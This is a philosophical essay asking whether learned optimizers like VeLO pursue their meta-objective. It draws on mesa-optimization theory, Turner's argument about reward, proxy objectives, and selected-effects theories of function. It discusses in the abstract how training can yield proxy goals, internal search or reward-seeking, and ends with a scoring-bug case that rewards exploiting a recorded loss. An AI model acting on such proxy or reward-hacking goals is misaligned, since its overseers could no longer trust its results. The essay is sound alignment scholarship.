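Expected performance over a task distribution is well defined only if the distribution is well defined. The proportions in VeLO's mix of tasks partly reflect limits on compute, not only which tasks the developers thought important. The program drew fast tasks more often than slow ones to save compute, and the central machine discarded estimates that arrived too late, which was more likely for slow tasks.

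Records of separate runs also can't distinguish this candidate from the objective of a good result on the current run, because both lead to the same updates in every such run. What an optimizer does to one image classifier has no effect on any other run. The updates are the same even when the rule lacks information about its task and has to compromise, as the toy rule does between a = 1 and a = 3. A rule that pursued only the current run's score, with the same lack of information, would make the same compromise.

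The designers' wish is harder to specify. Rezk and colleagues list many things people want from an optimizer, including few steps, little computing time, a good final solution, good results on new data, little tuning and consistency across tasks. An optimizer can do well on one of these and badly on another, so "fast and useful training" does not rank all the possible rules unless people agree on how to weight the criteria.

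The scores covered only part of what users want. VeLO's score included the final training loss but not validation loss or the time VeLO takes to compute an update. Its developers list better control over training and validation loss as an open problem. Huang and colleagues met a related difficulty when they trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Learned optimizers tended to overfit with the amount of data augmentation (random changes to the training images) that suited AdamW, meaning that the models fitted their training images at the expense of new ones. Stronger augmentation helped. The overfitting is more consistent with pursuing low training loss than with pursuing what users want.

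### Was there ever one meta-objective?

Even the score used in meta-training may not be a single thing. Huang and colleagues changed theirs continuously:

score = (1 − α) · imitation error + α · task loss

The imitation error measures how far an update differs in direction and size from that of an expert optimizer, AdamW or Muon. As the weight α rose from 0 to 1 during meta-training, the search went from rewarding only agreement with the expert to rewarding only low task loss. The expert also contributed to the updates, and its share shrank as α rose. "The objective this rule was selected for" could therefore refer to the final score, which counts only task loss, or to the whole sequence of scores used during meta-training.

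VeLO's score was nominally the final training loss throughout, but two features of the search changed what it optimized. One is smoothing. Because VeLO's search averaged over random perturbations of θ, it minimized a blurred version of the score, for which Metz and colleagues had given the formula in 2018:

smoothed score(θ) = average of score(θ + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution of variance σ²

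VeLO's developers used σ² = 0.01. In the two-step toy example, the same amount of smoothing moves the best θ for final loss from 0.425 to 0.369. An overly large step does great damage on the steep task, so smoothing favors a θ whose neighbors also avoid such steps. The smoothed score is the average result of many slightly different rules, not the final loss of the rule with weights θ. The estimates that guided VeLO's search therefore never scored the exact rule that people can now download, though the developers did test unperturbed versions separately.

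The other feature, rescaling each task's gradient to the same length before averaging, does more damage. In the one-step toy example, when θ is between ⅓ and 1, flat tasks push θ up and steep tasks push it down. Rescaling makes these pushes exactly +1 and −1, so with equal numbers of both tasks they cancel, and the search can stop anywhere in that range. If 51% of the tasks are flat, θ climbs to 1, and if 49% are flat, it falls to ⅓. Without rescaling, the same change in the mix would move the best θ only from 0.358 to 0.356.

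With one parameter, one can still construct a function that following the rescaled gradients would minimize, but with many parameters, such a function may not exist. The changes in a function's value around any closed loop must sum to zero, because the loop ends at the point where it began. The changes calculated from rescaled gradients do not generally sum to zero around a loop.

Metz and colleagues point out a further problem, which is that the rescaled step can go the wrong way when the score is random. Suppose a gradient estimate is +10 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. The true average is +0.1, so θ should go down. After rescaling, the average is −0.8, and the search moves θ up.

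The developers kept the rescaling because it worked better than the alternatives they tried. They had written formulas by hand to bring each kind of loss into a range from −10 to 10, but meta-training on those values gave worse results, so they used the formulas only to monitor progress. The progress charts still need a new scale partway through because the mix of tasks changed between phases of meta-training.

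This indeterminacy arises only when tasks are combined. On any one task, VeLO's developers had a definite score, the final training loss, but they had no definite way to trade a better result on one task against a worse result on another. So the claim that VeLO pursues a low final loss on the current task is clear enough to be true or false, but the claim that it pursues its meta-objective across all tasks together does not specify a single quantity.

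### What would separate the candidates?

| Candidate | Is it well defined? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner loss of the current task | Yes, once a task supplies a loss | Steady movement in a direction where that loss is flat |
| Final loss of the run | Yes, once the length is fixed | Early gains that make the end of the run worse |
| Average loss of the run | Yes, once the length is fixed | Early losses that later gains do not make up for |
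| Validation loss | Yes, if there is validation data | Continued training after a validation loss among the rule's inputs has started to rise |
| Expected score over all tasks | Only with a fixed mix and weighting | Nothing that would not also count against the current run's score |
| The designers' wish | Not without weights for its parts | Depends on the weights |
| A proxy | Yes, if someone names it | The behavior stops where it no longer helps the score |

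A proxy can get a perfect score. In the one-step toy example, every run starts at x = 1, so the rule "subtract 1 from x" reaches zero loss on both tasks without using the gradient. Starting a run at x = −1 shows that the rule is only a proxy, because it moves x to −2 and quadruples the loss.

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of test to a real learned optimizer, which they had selected for low average validation loss on about 6,000 tasks. They ran it on the loss ½(x − y)², which is zero everywhere on the line x = y. Adam went to the nearest point on that line. The learned optimizer also approached the line, but drifted toward the origin at the same time.

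The loss does not explain the drift, since every point on the line has the same loss. Validation loss does not either, because this test function involves no data and so has no validation set. Small weights often help a network do well on new data, so meta-training probably favored a rule that shrinks weights, and the rule kept shrinking them here, where this brought no benefit. A proxy fits this result best of the candidates in the table. AdamW's weight decay, which takes one line of code, would produce a similar drift.

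To tell whether a learned optimizer pursues final loss or average loss, we need tasks where a slow start leads to a better finish. VeLO's flat stretches in the middle of runs fit the pursuit of final loss better. Moudgil and colleagues also attribute its unusual weight updates on a large image classifier to its final-loss objective. In the same experiment, however, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps, even though Celo2 was selected for average loss. Some of this success came from the researchers, who had tuned Celo2's step size and given it a hand-written schedule. Still, a rule can do very well on a score it was not selected for, so a good final loss is weak evidence that a rule pursues final loss.

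## Why hold that a learned optimizer pursues nothing?

All of these candidates may be wrong, because a learned optimizer may have no goal at all. On the deflationary view, a learned update rule has no goal that an equivalent hand-designed rule would lack. If hand-designed optimizers pursue nothing, then learned ones pursue nothing either. But someone who thinks that gradient descent pursues a low loss can accept the deflationary view and say the same about VeLO. Either way, the view denies that meta-training adds a further goal, such as the meta-objective.

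The simplest argument that a learned optimizer pursues nothing is that its behavior can be predicted from its arithmetic alone. The toy rule x ← x − 0.357g multiplies and subtracts, and a full description of these operations is enough to predict every update without reference to a goal. VeLO does far more arithmetic, but of the same kind. This argument is incomplete, because a full description of a chess computer's circuits is also enough to predict every move without reference to checkmate. Defenders of the view have to explain what a chess computer has that an update rule lacks.

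### Optimized or optimizing

The usual argument is that pursuing an objective requires search. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, what someone or something optimized it to do, from its goal, what it optimizes for. To have a goal in this sense, a system must meet their definition of an optimizer by searching its options using an objective represented inside it. Whether it does so depends on its internal algorithm, not its behavior. Their counterexample to judging by behavior is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself runs no algorithm.

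*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* discusses a looser definition, under which a system optimizes for something if there is more of it than there would be with the system missing or randomly scrambled. The example counts against this definition because a bottle cap meets it. So does any good learned optimizer, since random weights would train models much worse. The post argues that the definition also excludes real optimizers. Its argument is based on Frankfurt cases, philosophers' examples in which a person acts by choice although a hidden backup would otherwise have brought about the same result. For a training run, the backup could be a program that switches to a well-tuned Adam whenever the current optimizer is missing or stalls. Removing the optimizer would then hardly change the final loss, so it would fail the test, even though a backup that never runs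 cannot affect what the optimizer is doing.

In an interview with Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave another reason for looking inside a model. Its behavior in training cannot show whether it has an internal objective or a collection of heuristics, even though the two kinds of model may act differently elsewhere. For example, he guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, mostly had heuristics that training had selected because they won games, even though it looked as if it was trying to win.

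The mechanisms that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in learned optimizers, such as momentum and clipping, are heuristics, and nobody has found a learned optimizer that compares candidate updates. On the evidence so far, current learned optimizers have a purpose but no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

Hubinger and colleagues do not conclude that learned optimizers pursue nothing. They mention meta-learned systems that help to tune gradient descent, allow that these are "a kind of learned optimizer", and set them aside as outside the paper's scope, without saying whether they have goals. Their subject is mesa-optimization, where a model trained for some other task, such as solving mazes, comes to optimize internally because this helps with the task. A learned optimizer, by contrast, is trained to optimize. In a footnote, they cite the 2016 work of Andrychowicz and colleagues as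 evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms.

The boundary is also unclear in practice. In a method called RL², a reinforcement-learning system learns to run a second learning algorithm in its internal activity, and this second algorithm works without changing the system's weights. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* counts this as learned optimization in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Hubinger told Filan that RL² was the closest existing case, but that nobody could see inside such models well enough to know whether they searched.

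### The trouble with gradient descent

Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters and improve them with respect to an objective. But gradient descent, the most common learning algorithm, computes a slope at one point and takes a step, without ever scoring two candidates and keeping the better one. The evolution strategies used in meta-training come much closer to that when they try θ at 0.31 and 0.29 and compare the results.

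Gradient descent counts as a search only if "search" covers any movement through a space of options that uses information about which ones are better. A gradient carries such information. For example, a gradient of 3 at x = 1 implies that moving to x = 0.99 would lower the loss by about 0.03. But a learned optimizer receives the same gradient, so on this broad reading it normally takes part in a search too. On a strict reading, which requires a system to generate options and score them, neither counts as a search.

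Requiring a represented objective leads to the same result. A training program contains code for the loss, but outside the update rule. Neither gradient descent nor VeLO therefore represents an objective if "the system" is the update rule alone, while both represent the inner loss if it is the whole program. The definition supports the deflationary comparison under either boundary. It supports the stronger claim, that a learned optimizer pursues nothing, only under the narrow boundary or the strict reading, and in both cases the same claim applies to gradient descent.

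Even on the broad reading, a learned rule and gradient descent are not quite equal. Apart from noise, a small enough gradient step lowers the loss unless the slope is already zero, by the definition of a gradient. A learned rule has no such guarantee. The earlier rule, for example, drifted toward the origin along the line x = y even though moving that way did not lower the loss. Meta-training can therefore produce a rule that pursues the inner loss less faithfully than gradient descent does.

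### Does a goal have to be written down?

The best answer to the structural argument is that a process can optimize something without representing it anywhere. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, a forum post, argues that evolution fails Hubinger and colleagues' definition because nothing in nature represents fitness. A commenter replied that this should not matter. Specialized hardware could make exactly the same weight updates as an ordinary training program without ever computing the objective, and the results would be the same for the same reasons. The commenter's example is one line of code, which in mathematical notation is

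y ← y · (1.5 − ny²/2)

Repeating this line brings y closer to 1/√n if y starts close enough. With n = 4 and y starting at 0.4, the next values are 0.472 and 0.498. The quantity being minimized, |n − 1/y²|, falls from 2.25 to 0.49 and then 0.04. Whoever derived the line used this objective to work out the update, but the line itself never computes it.

The names in a program's code don't establish its objective either. Filan described a program with a variable called "my_utility", which measures the length of a path through a maze, and a function called "my_maximizer", which minimizes that length. The program finds the shortest path, and Hubinger agreed that its objective is the opposite of what the names suggest. A quantity is an objective because of how the rest of the program uses it. If so, it is hard to see why an optimizer must store the quantity at all, provided its updates are the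 same as they would be if it did.

The commenter also guessed that Hubinger and colleagues had included the requirement because, without some restriction, everything counts as optimizing something. A trained model perfectly maximizes the function that equals 1 for that exact model and 0 for anything else, and a rock maximizes the equivalent function for itself. The commenter proposed a weaker restriction, that someone inspecting the mechanism should be able to work out the objective fairly directly, without simulating the whole process. The post's author came to agree that the original requirement needed changing.

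Simple update rules do pass this weaker test. Anyone who reads x ← x − 0.357g can see that it moves x toward a lower loss, whatever loss g comes from. Lion passes too, though it also shrinks weights. The meta-objective can't be read from either rule, since a step size of 0.425 could have come from scoring the final loss or the summed relative loss. Even the researchers who analyzed the recurrent rule trained on MNIST lack a complete account of its mechanism. A low inner loss can therefore count as the goal of gradient descent and of the simplest learned rules, but the test gives no reason to add the meta-objective.

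Requiring a system to search before it counts as having a goal also has counterexamples. *Selection vs Control* discusses guided missiles, which may track a target with a simple model of its position and compute their course from a formula. If so, they don't choose among alternatives and have no "goal" in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, although they reason about how to hit something. The post also treats plants as very complex thermostats, which achieve complicated results with no explicit target. Hubinger called the thermostat an edge case. Like the missile, a learned optimizer cannot try an action and take it back, because each update changes the only copy of the model it is training.

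One can either deny that missiles have goals or drop the requirement that a goal involve search. The structural argument does not settle this choice. It shows that known learned optimizers lack a represented objective that they use to search. This means they have no goal only if every goal must be such an objective.

### Could meta-training produce a search?

Even the narrower conclusion applies only to the rules that people have examined. Hubinger and colleagues give a rough model of when training would favor an internal search. Suppose the outer process can supply P units of optimization, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. It can spend some of them, f(s), on building a system that does s units of searching for itself in each new situation. It spends the rest on tuning heuristics, which it must spread over N situations that all need different behavior.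 Each situation then gets

(P − f(s))/N + s

Suppose training has P = 100 units of optimization available, and producing a system that does s units of search at run time uses f(s) = 10s of them. The remaining units are divided evenly among heuristics for each situation. With 5 situations, heuristics alone (s = 0) provide 20 units per situation, while maximum search (s = 10) provides only 10. With 20 situations, heuristics alone provide 5 units and maximum search still provides 10. More varied conditions therefore favor systems that search while they run.

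VeLO's meta-training tasks varied widely, and its LSTMs have memory, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to make internal search easier. They expect limits on computing time to make it harder, and an update rule must take little enough computing time to run at every step. Nobody has measured f(s) for a learned optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model. The formula gives a reason not to extend the structural argument from today's small rules to every rule that meta-training might produce.

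### Fixed weights screen off the meta-objective

A different argument makes no assumption about what goals look like inside. Once meta-training ends, an update depends on the weights θ, the optimizer's current state and its inputs. Given these, the meta-objective makes no further difference:

P(update | θ, state, inputs, meta-objective) = P(update | θ, state, inputs)

Philosophers say in such cases that θ, the state and the inputs "screen off" the meta-objective. With x = 1 and a = 3, the toy rule changes x by −1.07, which anyone can compute from 0.357 and the gradient of 3. Deleting every record of meta-training would not change the result. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about trained models in general, saying that after training a model's output "no longer depends on the base objective", the score used to train it. On this argument, if the meta-objective cannot affect anything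 the rule does, the rule cannot be pursuing it.

The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. The present state of a person's brain also screens off this morning's decision to catch a train, yet the person is still trying to catch it, because the decision left something in the brain that guides what they do now. From the same premise, Hubinger and colleagues conclude that when a trained model is itself an optimizer, its own internal objective, rather than the score used in training, determines what its behavior aims at. In principle, θ could contain such an objective, and it could even match the meta-objective.

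The final loss of the current run has no influence on earlier updates, but this does not show that a learned optimizer pursues nothing, because no future event influences the present. A chess computer's eventual win does not cause its current move either, though a prediction of that win may. The argument also does not apply to the inner loss, because the gradient carries information about that loss into every update.

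The meta-objective is also still needed to explain some facts about the optimizer. θ and g are enough to explain why x moved by −1.07, but explaining why θ is 0.357 rather than 0.425 requires mentioning the score and the horizon. Whether this kind of historical explanation is enough to make something a goal is a separate dispute.

Freezing θ matters less to the argument than it seems. Hubinger made a related point to Filan about systems that keep learning while in use: such a system still handles each new case using what it learned earlier, and any correction comes afterwards. If meta-training never stopped, each update would likewise depend only on the current θ, but the larger system, which includes meta-training, would behave differently. Suppose the steep tasks in the one-step toy example change from a = 3 to a = 6. The frozen rule would keep its step size of 0.357 and increase the loss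 on those tasks. Continued meta-training would lower θ to 37/217, or about 0.171, and one step would then nearly solve them.

So the rule responds to the meta-objective only while meta-training is still changing it. People may also run on heuristics much of the time, as Hubinger suggested in the interview, but they can revise those heuristics by planning. With a learned optimizer, a separate program did the revising, and it had stopped before anyone used the rule.

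The screening-off argument therefore shows that the meta-objective cannot guide updates from outside the rule. It leaves open whether the rule has a goal, including a represented one. If a frozen rule pursues the meta-objective, something in its weights, state or inputs must guide its updates.

### Organisms that do not seek fitness

Biologists have long had a version of this dispute. Natural selection favors traits that raise inclusive fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its offspring and other relatives. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that this does not make organisms seek fitness. They oppose what they call the correspondence program, which treats present behavior as an attempt to maximize fitness in present circumstances. Past selection built an organism's mechanisms without foresight, and because the organism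 receives its genes at conception, current selection can shape only later generations. The organism's behavior therefore suits present conditions to the extent that they resemble past ones.

Tooby and Cosmides blame the mistake partly on people's fondness for explaining things by purpose. They note that even physicists will say that a muon, an unstable particle, "wants" to decay. Selection works by feedback, so it looks like goal-seeking, and people then attribute evolution's apparent goal to the organism.

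A learned optimizer is closely analogous to an organism, because its θ is fixed before it is applied to a new task, just as an organism's genes are fixed before it encounters its environment. Some of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' rules contain an internal timer that runs even when the gradient is zero, which illustrates a mechanism suited to past conditions. Explaining the timer's smaller steps as an attempt to settle into a solution would be the mistake that Tooby and Cosmides describe.

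But they allow that organisms can have goals. Some psychological mechanisms, they write, regulate behavior by feedback to bring about an internally represented state of the world. An animal that moves into the sun until it is warm enough may be seeking warmth, though it has never sought fitness. By this analogy, we can't infer that something seeks fitness because it was selected for fitness, but it may still have other goals. The toy rule meets half of their description of a goal-seeking mechanism. On its training tasks, it uses feedback to bring x toward zero from either side, but it stores no target.

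*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. This comparison suits meta-training, where people choose the score. But it doesn't settle whether a learned optimizer pursues its objective, because animals may or may not pursue what they were bred for. Cows bred for high milk yields don't try to produce more milk, while many sheepdogs bred for herding seem eager to herd.

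A more important difference is that no animal can sense its inclusive fitness, whereas most learned optimizers receive gradients of a loss closely related to their score. The optimizers therefore have information that an animal would need to pursue what selection favored.

*There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* contrasts evolution, which can go in circles, with training on a fixed loss. In side-blotched lizards, for example, the common throat colors change in a repeating cycle, so there is no single quantity that evolution is always increasing. This contrast is weaker for VeLO than for ordinary training, because VeLO's meta-training uses rescaled gradients and so may not follow the slope of any single function either.

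### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, in which training uses a numerical reward to adjust a policy, the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Turner argues that trained policies do not generally optimize reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but it does not follow that the policy comes to value reward. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained in mazes where every door is red. Rewarding it for reaching doors favors seeking red things as much as seeking doors.

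The meta-training score has the same kind of effect. In the one-step toy example, the search compared two mean losses to decide which way to move θ, and neither loss became part of the rule.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* is a forum question about Turner's claim. It includes a reply by the writer gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Much of the disagreement is about which algorithms matter. Turner had in mind methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of its surroundings. A system that predicts the reward from each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction does choose its actions for the sake of reward, or at least predicted reward. Gwern's reply would apply to a learned optimizer that predicted its own score and used that prediction to choose updates, but no one has found one.

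Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than before, partly because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about it. This could not happen in a rule like VeLO, which works on gradients and statistics and has never learned about rewards or losses from text.

Another reply separates the target of a reinforcement-learning algorithm from the target of the policy it trains. The algorithm may reliably increase reward while the policy has some other goal. A learned optimizer occupies both positions. In the outer loop it is trained, like the policy, and Turner's argument implies that scoring it on the meta-objective does not by itself give it that goal. In the inner loop it is the training algorithm, so the argument applies to the model it trains. An image classifier need not have low loss as its goal just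 because VeLO lowered its loss. Turner's argument does not settle whether VeLO or gradient descent has low loss as its goal.

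## Does being selected for an effect make that effect a goal?

A learned optimizer has its present weights because similar weights lowered losses during meta-training. Some philosophers think this kind of history gives a thing its function. If they are right, a learned optimizer may have the function of producing a low final loss even if nothing inside it represents that loss. The selection view goes further and holds that being selected for an objective, alone or with further conditions, is enough for pursuing it. Its defenders have to show that selection gives the optimizer a function and that this function is also a goal.

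### Functions as selected effects

*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) lists what a theory of function should explain. Such a theory should distinguish functions from lucky accidents, since a nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing is its function. It should show how a function can explain why a trait exists, as when biologists say zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. It should also allow for malfunction, because a broken arm still has functions it cannot perform.

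Larry Wright offered an early definition in 1973, which Tugby, in *Teleology*, discusses. X has the function Z if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

This covers chairs as well as hearts, since people make certain kinds of chairs because they are comfortable to sit on. The word "because" is difficult here, since a heart's pumping today cannot explain why that heart grew.

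*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines an item's function by its history. Roughly, an item has the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier items that performed F, partly thanks to the features copied, and if it exists because they did so. Hearts, for example, exist because ancestors' hearts pumped blood. An item can also derive a function from whatever produced it, if the producer has the function F and normally achieves F by making items of this kind. New inventions can have functions in this way, since Millikan thinks that people's intentions have functions too. A can opener that works on a new principle is for opening cans, even if it never opens one.

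Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a similar theory for biology, in which a trait's proper function is the effect that natural selection favored it for. The two philosophers disagree about what kind of theory this is. Neander defends it as an analysis of a concept, while Millikan compares hers to the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, which describes what water is rather than what people have in mind when they use the word.

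These theories appeal to history largely to explain how things can malfunction. Suppose a copying error changes the toy rule's step size from 0.357 to 3.57, so that the copy increases the loss at every step on both flat and steep tasks. Most people would call the copy a broken optimizer rather than a working device for raising losses. The basis for that description is the copy's history, not its current behavior, because it is a faulty copy of a rule that people kept for lowering losses. Millikan makes the same argument with diseased hearts. A theory based only on what a thing can do now has trouble explaining why a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping.

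Garson accepts most of this but sees no reason to require copying. Synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals, do not reproduce, but they compete. In a newborn rat, several neurons connect to each muscle fiber, but only one still does two weeks later. Garson argues that the surviving connection's function is whatever it did that made it outlast the others. He defines a trait's function as the activity that led to its differential reproduction or differential retention (lasting longer than its rivals) within a population.

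The condition "within a population" is meant to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson argued that the rocks are not a population because one rock's erosion does not affect another's. Critics then pointed to rocks in a tumbler, which grind against each other. In a later paper, Garson agrees that his earlier conditions fail to exclude such cases and that the theory needs revising.

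### Does meta-training give a rule a function?

Meta-training satisfies Wright's formula. The toy rule contains 0.357 because this value gives the lowest mean final loss, and the low loss is a consequence of using that value. But the formula may be too easy to satisfy. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom because every other position is higher, and nobody thinks its position has the function of keeping it low.

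Whether meta-training involves the copying that Millikan describes depends on the search method. The program search that produced Lion fits her description well, because each new program was an altered copy of an earlier one that had done well. VeLO's search worked differently, as the toy example shows. At θ = 0.30, the trials at 0.31 and 0.29 give an estimated slope of −0.8 for the mean loss. With an outer step size of 0.02, θ moves to 0.316. Neither trial used that value, so the new rule is not a copy of a rule that did well. One could call it a slightly altered copy of the rule with θ = 0.30, but the search never ran that rule.

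After meta-training, people download copies of VeLO, partly because earlier copies trained networks well. These copies therefore have a proper function, which is whatever effect leads people to keep copying the file. That effect need not match the meta-objective. It might be decent results without tuning rather than the lowest possible final training loss.

VeLO can also have a function derived from the meta-training program that produced it, because engineers built that program to produce rules that reach a low final loss. Adam has a function for much the same reason, since its designers intended it to train networks well. Having a derived function therefore gives learned rules no advantage over hand-designed ones.

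Neander's theory concerns natural selection, and Garson presents his as a theory of biological functions, so neither strictly applies to software. Meta-training might still have the structure that Garson requires. In VeLO's search, both perturbed versions of the rule are discarded after their runs, including the one that did better. Only θ lasts, and it has no rivals. A defender could reply that the search retains a tendency, such as taking slightly larger steps. Garson describes trial-and-error learning this way: when an animal tries several behaviors and then repeats the one that brought food, its disposition toward that behavior has outlasted the alternatives. Comparing 0.31 with 0.29 might be similar enough to count as differential retention. A clearer case occurred when VeLO's developers discarded a version that had begun to diverge on test tasks and went back to an earlier one.

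The argument is much weaker for a search that calculates the slope of the score directly and follows it, because such a search has a single rule and no competing variants. The closest parallel in Garson's paper is Hebb's rule, by which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one frequently activates the other. Garson denies that Hebb's rule alone creates functions, because it involves no selection. He thinks it at most amplifies existing functions.

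| What a function requires | Program search (Lion) | Comparing perturbed rules (VeLO) | Following a calculated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect explains why the rule is there | Met | Met | Met |
| The rule is a copy of rules that had the effect | Met | Only through later downloads | Only through later downloads |
| The rule's producer had this effect as its purpose | Met | Met | Met |
| One variant outlasted or outbred others in a population | Met | Arguable | Not met |

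The last row has an odd consequence for the one-step toy example. Calculus gives a slope of −0.8 at θ = 0.30, the same as the two trials gave, and the two methods agree at every other θ because the score is a quadratic function of θ. A search by trials and a search by calculus would therefore pass through the same values and end with the same rule, yet at most one of them would give it a function in Garson's sense. A selection theorist can accept this, since functions are supposed to depend on history, but these histories differ only in whether a computer ran the variants or calculated what running them would have shown.

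A broader notion of selection would avoid the problem. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, describes the French philosopher's view, from around 1900, that selection occurs whenever one possibility becomes real instead of another because of an apparent advantage. For Goblot this included both natural selection, where the possibilities are tried out, and intelligent design, where someone judges them in advance. All three kinds of search in the table would count, and so would writing Adam by hand. Garson rejects the proposal because he thinks human choice and natural selection are not two forms of a single process. Meta-training has elements of both, since people choose the score and a program then tests which rules do well on it.

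### From function to goal

There is thus a good case that learned optimizers have functions, but something can have a function without having a goal. A heart has the function of pumping blood, yet it does not try to pump blood or pursue anything else. Kidneys and zebra stripes also have functions but no goals.

Millikan comes closest to defending the step from function to goal. She offers her definition as a theory of purpose as well as function, and applies it to fleeing, stalking and hunting. These words describe what a behavior is for, whether or not it succeeds. An animal that catches nothing all day is still hunting, on her view, because of the behavior's history. By the same reasoning, an update that raises the loss, as the toy rule's updates do on a task with a = 6, could still be an attempt to lower it. Her theory explains well how an activity can fail at its purpose. But a heartbeat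 also has a purpose in her sense, so the theory does not distinguish a heart from a hunting animal, and that is the distinction that matters for learned optimizers.

Millikan discusses Wright's separate formula for goals, under which a system does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because of that tendency. The toy rule's updates tend to lower the loss on its training tasks, but whether they occur because of that tendency again depends on what "because" means. As Millikan reads him, Wright required only a strong correlation between what the system is disposed to do and what would bring about G. Gradient descent with a suitable step size meets that requirement without any history of selection. Millikan objects that any threshold for the strength of the correlation would be arbitrary.

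Okasha (2022) distinguishes functions from goals in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because only activities and processes can have goals. On this view, the weights θ can't have a goal, but the updates could, because they are activities. For some activities, the function and the goal seem to be the same. For example, attracting mates is both the function and the goal of a bird's dance.

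Heartbeats are activities too, so something else must distinguish them from the dance. Okasha notes that the goal of an animal's behavior can usually be restated as a goal of the animal. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, then that is also the swallow's goal in migrating. This does not work for internal processes such as a heartbeat. An update rule looks more like an organ than an animal, because it is one component of a training program that people set up and run.

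Okasha doubts that goals are always objective features of the world, since people readily see purpose where there is none. He thinks the most promising way to defend their reality is to require an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behavior. For example, a system might compare its actual state with the represented goal and act to reduce the difference. Selection for an outcome does not guarantee such a state. *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments show that they decide where to turn by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, although the route looks planned. The mechanisms researchers have found in learned optimizers, such as momentum, clipping and timers, are much closer to the spider's rule than to a represented goal.

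Other philosophers think that functions depend on goals, in which case inferring a goal from a function gets things backwards. Tugby argues that something has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. He thinks selection cannot account for every function, because some things are useful in ways that no selection process favored. Sea turtles dig egg holes with their flippers, and digging is a function of the flippers whether or not they evolved for it. But not every effect is a function. Mist produces rainbows, for example, but producing them is not a function of mist.

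Tugby traces many goals to powers, which are present capacities directed toward some outcome, so a thing's past does not settle whether it has a goal. He also suggests that thermostats and houseplants arguably have goals. A training run might then have one too, but this would depend on how the run works, and a run that used Adam could have the same goal as one that used VeLO.

Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, define functions as regular contributions to the goals of organisms, namely survival, development, reproduction and helping others. In their example, a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar has a function as soon as it helps the bacterium, before any selection occurs. An optimizer is not an organism and has none of these goals, so its function must come from its usefulness to people. On this account, the goal of a low loss belongs to the people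 who want a well-trained model.

Selection might still determine what a goal is about. Many philosophers, including Garson, want to explain what an inner state represents by its function. Suppose researchers found a quantity inside VeLO's LSTM that controls the updates and correlates with both the final loss and the amount of noise in the gradients. Whether it represented the final loss could then depend on what meta-training had favored it for. On this version of the selection view, a goal requires a representation, and selection determines which outcome it represents. This works only if the history of selection points to a single function.

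### Flies or small dark things?

A standard example in this debate is the frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things. Where frogs evolved, most of these were flies and other edible insects, so the nerve cells that trigger the snap helped frogs to eat. A frog will also snap at a small pellet thrown past it. This is a mistake if the cells' function is to detect flies, but not if it is to detect small dark things. Every ancestor that caught a fly also caught a small dark thing, so the evolutionary history seems to support both descriptions, and philosophers have defended both.

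Learned optimizers raise the same problem. When a weight bounces from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, successive gradients point in opposite directions. A rule with momentum averages them, so they partly cancel. This can damp the oscillation, which lowers the loss and so improves the meta-training score. One can therefore describe the function of a learned momentum rule as damping oscillation or as lowering the loss.

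Okasha points out that when one effect leads to another and the later one is an advantage, the earlier one is too. Calling one of them "the" function is partly a decision about how to divide up a chain of causes, and he thinks the same is probably true of "the" goal. Selection theorists can accept all the effects in the chain, since their theories allow a trait several functions. But this weakens the selection view of goals. If each of these functions were also a goal, the momentum rule would pursue the cancelling of gradients just as much as a low loss, and saying that it pursues its meta-objective would name only one of its many goals.

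When two effects can occur separately, we can ask which one the selection process would favor. We can't rerun the evolution of frogs with inedible flies, but we can easily rerun meta-training. In the toy example with a horizon of two steps, a step size of ⅓ would prevent oscillation. The weight would shrink steadily on the flat task and reach zero in one step on the steep task, giving a mean final loss of 0.049. The search instead selects a step size of 0.425, which makes the weight change sign at every step on the steep task but lowers the mean final loss to 0.032. So the search favors a low final loss, and it favors damping only to the extent that damping lowers that loss.

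This test can also give an answer that the engineers would not like. Suppose the scoring program has a bug and records a loss of zero whenever the true loss is too large to store. The search would then favor rules that make the true loss that large, because it selects for a low recorded loss, which matches the true loss only while the program works. Any function that the rule derives from the engineers' intentions would be to lower the true loss, whereas a function that came from the search alone would be to lower the recorded loss. Garson mentions that Millikan's theory allows for such conflicts between direct and derived functions, and he does not count them against a theory.

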